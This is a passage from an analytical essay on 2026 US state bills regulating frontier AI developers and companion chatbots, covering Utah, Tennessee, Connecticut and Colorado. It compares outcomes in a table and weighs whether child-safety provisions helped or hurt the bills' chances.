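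ParentsRISE!, a group of parents who have lost children to online harms, asked legislative leaders to advance the bill. On the day it went back to the Rules Committee, 51 state lawmakers asked Trump to stop pressing states to drop such laws, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wrote as supporters of the administration's AI leadership. Only two of the 51 served in Utah, while thirteen came from Ohio. The letter may have mattered to the White House, but it could not give the bill more votes in the Utah House.

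Fiefia's second bill that session dealt only with companion chatbots. It would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person, and barred content promoting suicide or self-harm. PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026) records that the House voted 68–1 in favour and that the bill failed in the Senate on 5 March. Leaving out the frontier rules got Fiefia a floor vote in the House, but the bill was not enacted.

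In June, Fiefia beat sitting state senator Dan McCay in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The White House's opposition evidently did not ruin Fiefia with Republican voters, which may reassure other Republican legislators. The margin does not show that voters support frontier AI rules, since they choose between candidates for many reasons.

Tennessee Republicans tried a similar joint bill, HB 1898, which had 15 Republican sponsors and one Democrat, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). It would have required incident reports to the state attorney general and safety plans that covered risks to children. An analyst told a state advisory council that legislators had narrowed the bill considerably after a White House review (StateScoop, 2026). The House passed it in April, but it did not become law, according to a State of Tennessee research plan (2026). The White House refused to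 negotiate in Utah and apparently got changes in Tennessee, but neither state enacted a law.

### Connecticut's gain and Colorado's retreat

Connecticut passed the only broad package that covers frontier developers, SB 5. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat whose opposition had helped stop wider AI bills in 2024 and 2025, signed it on 27 May 2026. Its 39 sections also address companion chatbots, hiring software and social media, according to WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut's New Omnibus AI Law* (2026). The industry group CCIA had asked for a veto, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment".

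Workers gained more from SB 5 than from any other state bill discussed here. It requires employers to tell workers about the AI tools used to make decisions about them, and to notify the state's Labor Department when AI or other automation leads to a mass layoff or plant closure (Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut's Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate*). Senators Hawley and Warner want a similar layoff notice nationally.

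The frontier part of SB 5 is thinner. It protects whistleblowers at every company that trains models above 10²⁶ operations and adds governance duties for large ones, according to Hunton. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) does not count Connecticut among the states with comprehensive frontier rules. Safety advocates got less from this omnibus bill than from narrower bills in other states. The bill's range does not prove that parents, unions and safety groups lobbied for one another, because legislators can combine separate requests into one bill.

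Coalitions have to keep defending a law after it passes, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when AI systems helped decide who got a job, a home or a loan. It had no provisions on frontier models. Legislators postponed its start and then, after the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, replaced it with the notice-based law of May 2026. Consumer and privacy groups had won the original vote, but companies had two years to weaken the act before anyone benefited from it. Illinois's audits also begin well after enactment.

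### Comparing the cases

| Bill | Main supporters | Frontier duties | Child or worker provisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety groups; actors' and service workers' unions | Safety plan, audits, shutdown ability, ban on releasing dangerous models, liability | None | Passed, then vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety groups; Anthropic | Published plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None | Law |
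| New York RAISE Act (2025–26) | Safety groups; more than 150 parents | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | None | Law, after a rewrite |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Safety groups; OpenAI and Anthropic | Similar to SB 53, plus annual audits | Moved to other bills | Law |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Child-safety and parents' groups | Similar to SB 53 | Child protection plan and incident reports | Died in the House |
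| Tennessee HB 1898 (2026) | Mostly Republican sponsors | Safety plan, incident reports | Assessment of risks to children | Passed the House, then died |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Democratic legislators | Whistleblower protection; more for large developers | Chatbot rules; notices about hiring tools and layoffs | Law |
| Colorado's rewrite (2026) | Governor Polis; critics of the 2024 act | None | Notices in place of stronger duties | Replaced the 2024 act |

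Of the seven frontier bills in the table, three of the four without child provisions became law, as did one of the three with them. This is weak evidence that child provisions hurt a bill's chances. If they made no difference and legislators had attached them to three of the seven bills at random, at most one of those three would have become law 37% of the time (in 13 of the 35 possible choices).

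The choice of cases matters too, since most bills fail whatever they contain. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* lists other frontier bills, including one in Nebraska with a child protection plan and ones in Massachusetts and Michigan without. None had become law by the time Illinois became the third state with comprehensive frontier rules. Counting the Nebraska, Massachusetts and Michigan bills, one of the four joint bills passed, as did three of the six others.

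Party control is a more serious problem for the comparison. The joint bills that failed were in Republican states, where legislators had a reason to worry about the White House, and the bills that passed were in Democratic states. Company support also varied. Crediting or blaming the child provisions assumes that Utah legislators would have treated a pure frontier bill differently, and Schultz's comments suggest they would have liked one even less.

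The state record supports some narrower conclusions. Child protection passes easily on its own in both Democratic and Republican states. Six states under Democratic control and eight under Republican control enacted companion-chatbot or similar laws in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Frontier provisions can still defeat a combined bill, since the White House opposed HB 286 despite its child protection plan. Negotiators who want a frontier law quickly may also drop the child protection provisions, as they did in Illinois, so parents who join such a campaign need to know beforehand whether their partners would accept that.

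A better test would compare bills within the same legislature. Fiefia will sit in the Utah Senate from January, and he could ask the same senators about three versions of his bill: the child protection plan alone, the frontier plan alone, and the two together. If the combined bill won senators whom the frontier plan alone did not, child safety would be adding votes for the frontier rule. If it won only some of the senators who supported the child protection plan, parents would be losing votes to help safety advocates. He could ask privately, before filing anything.
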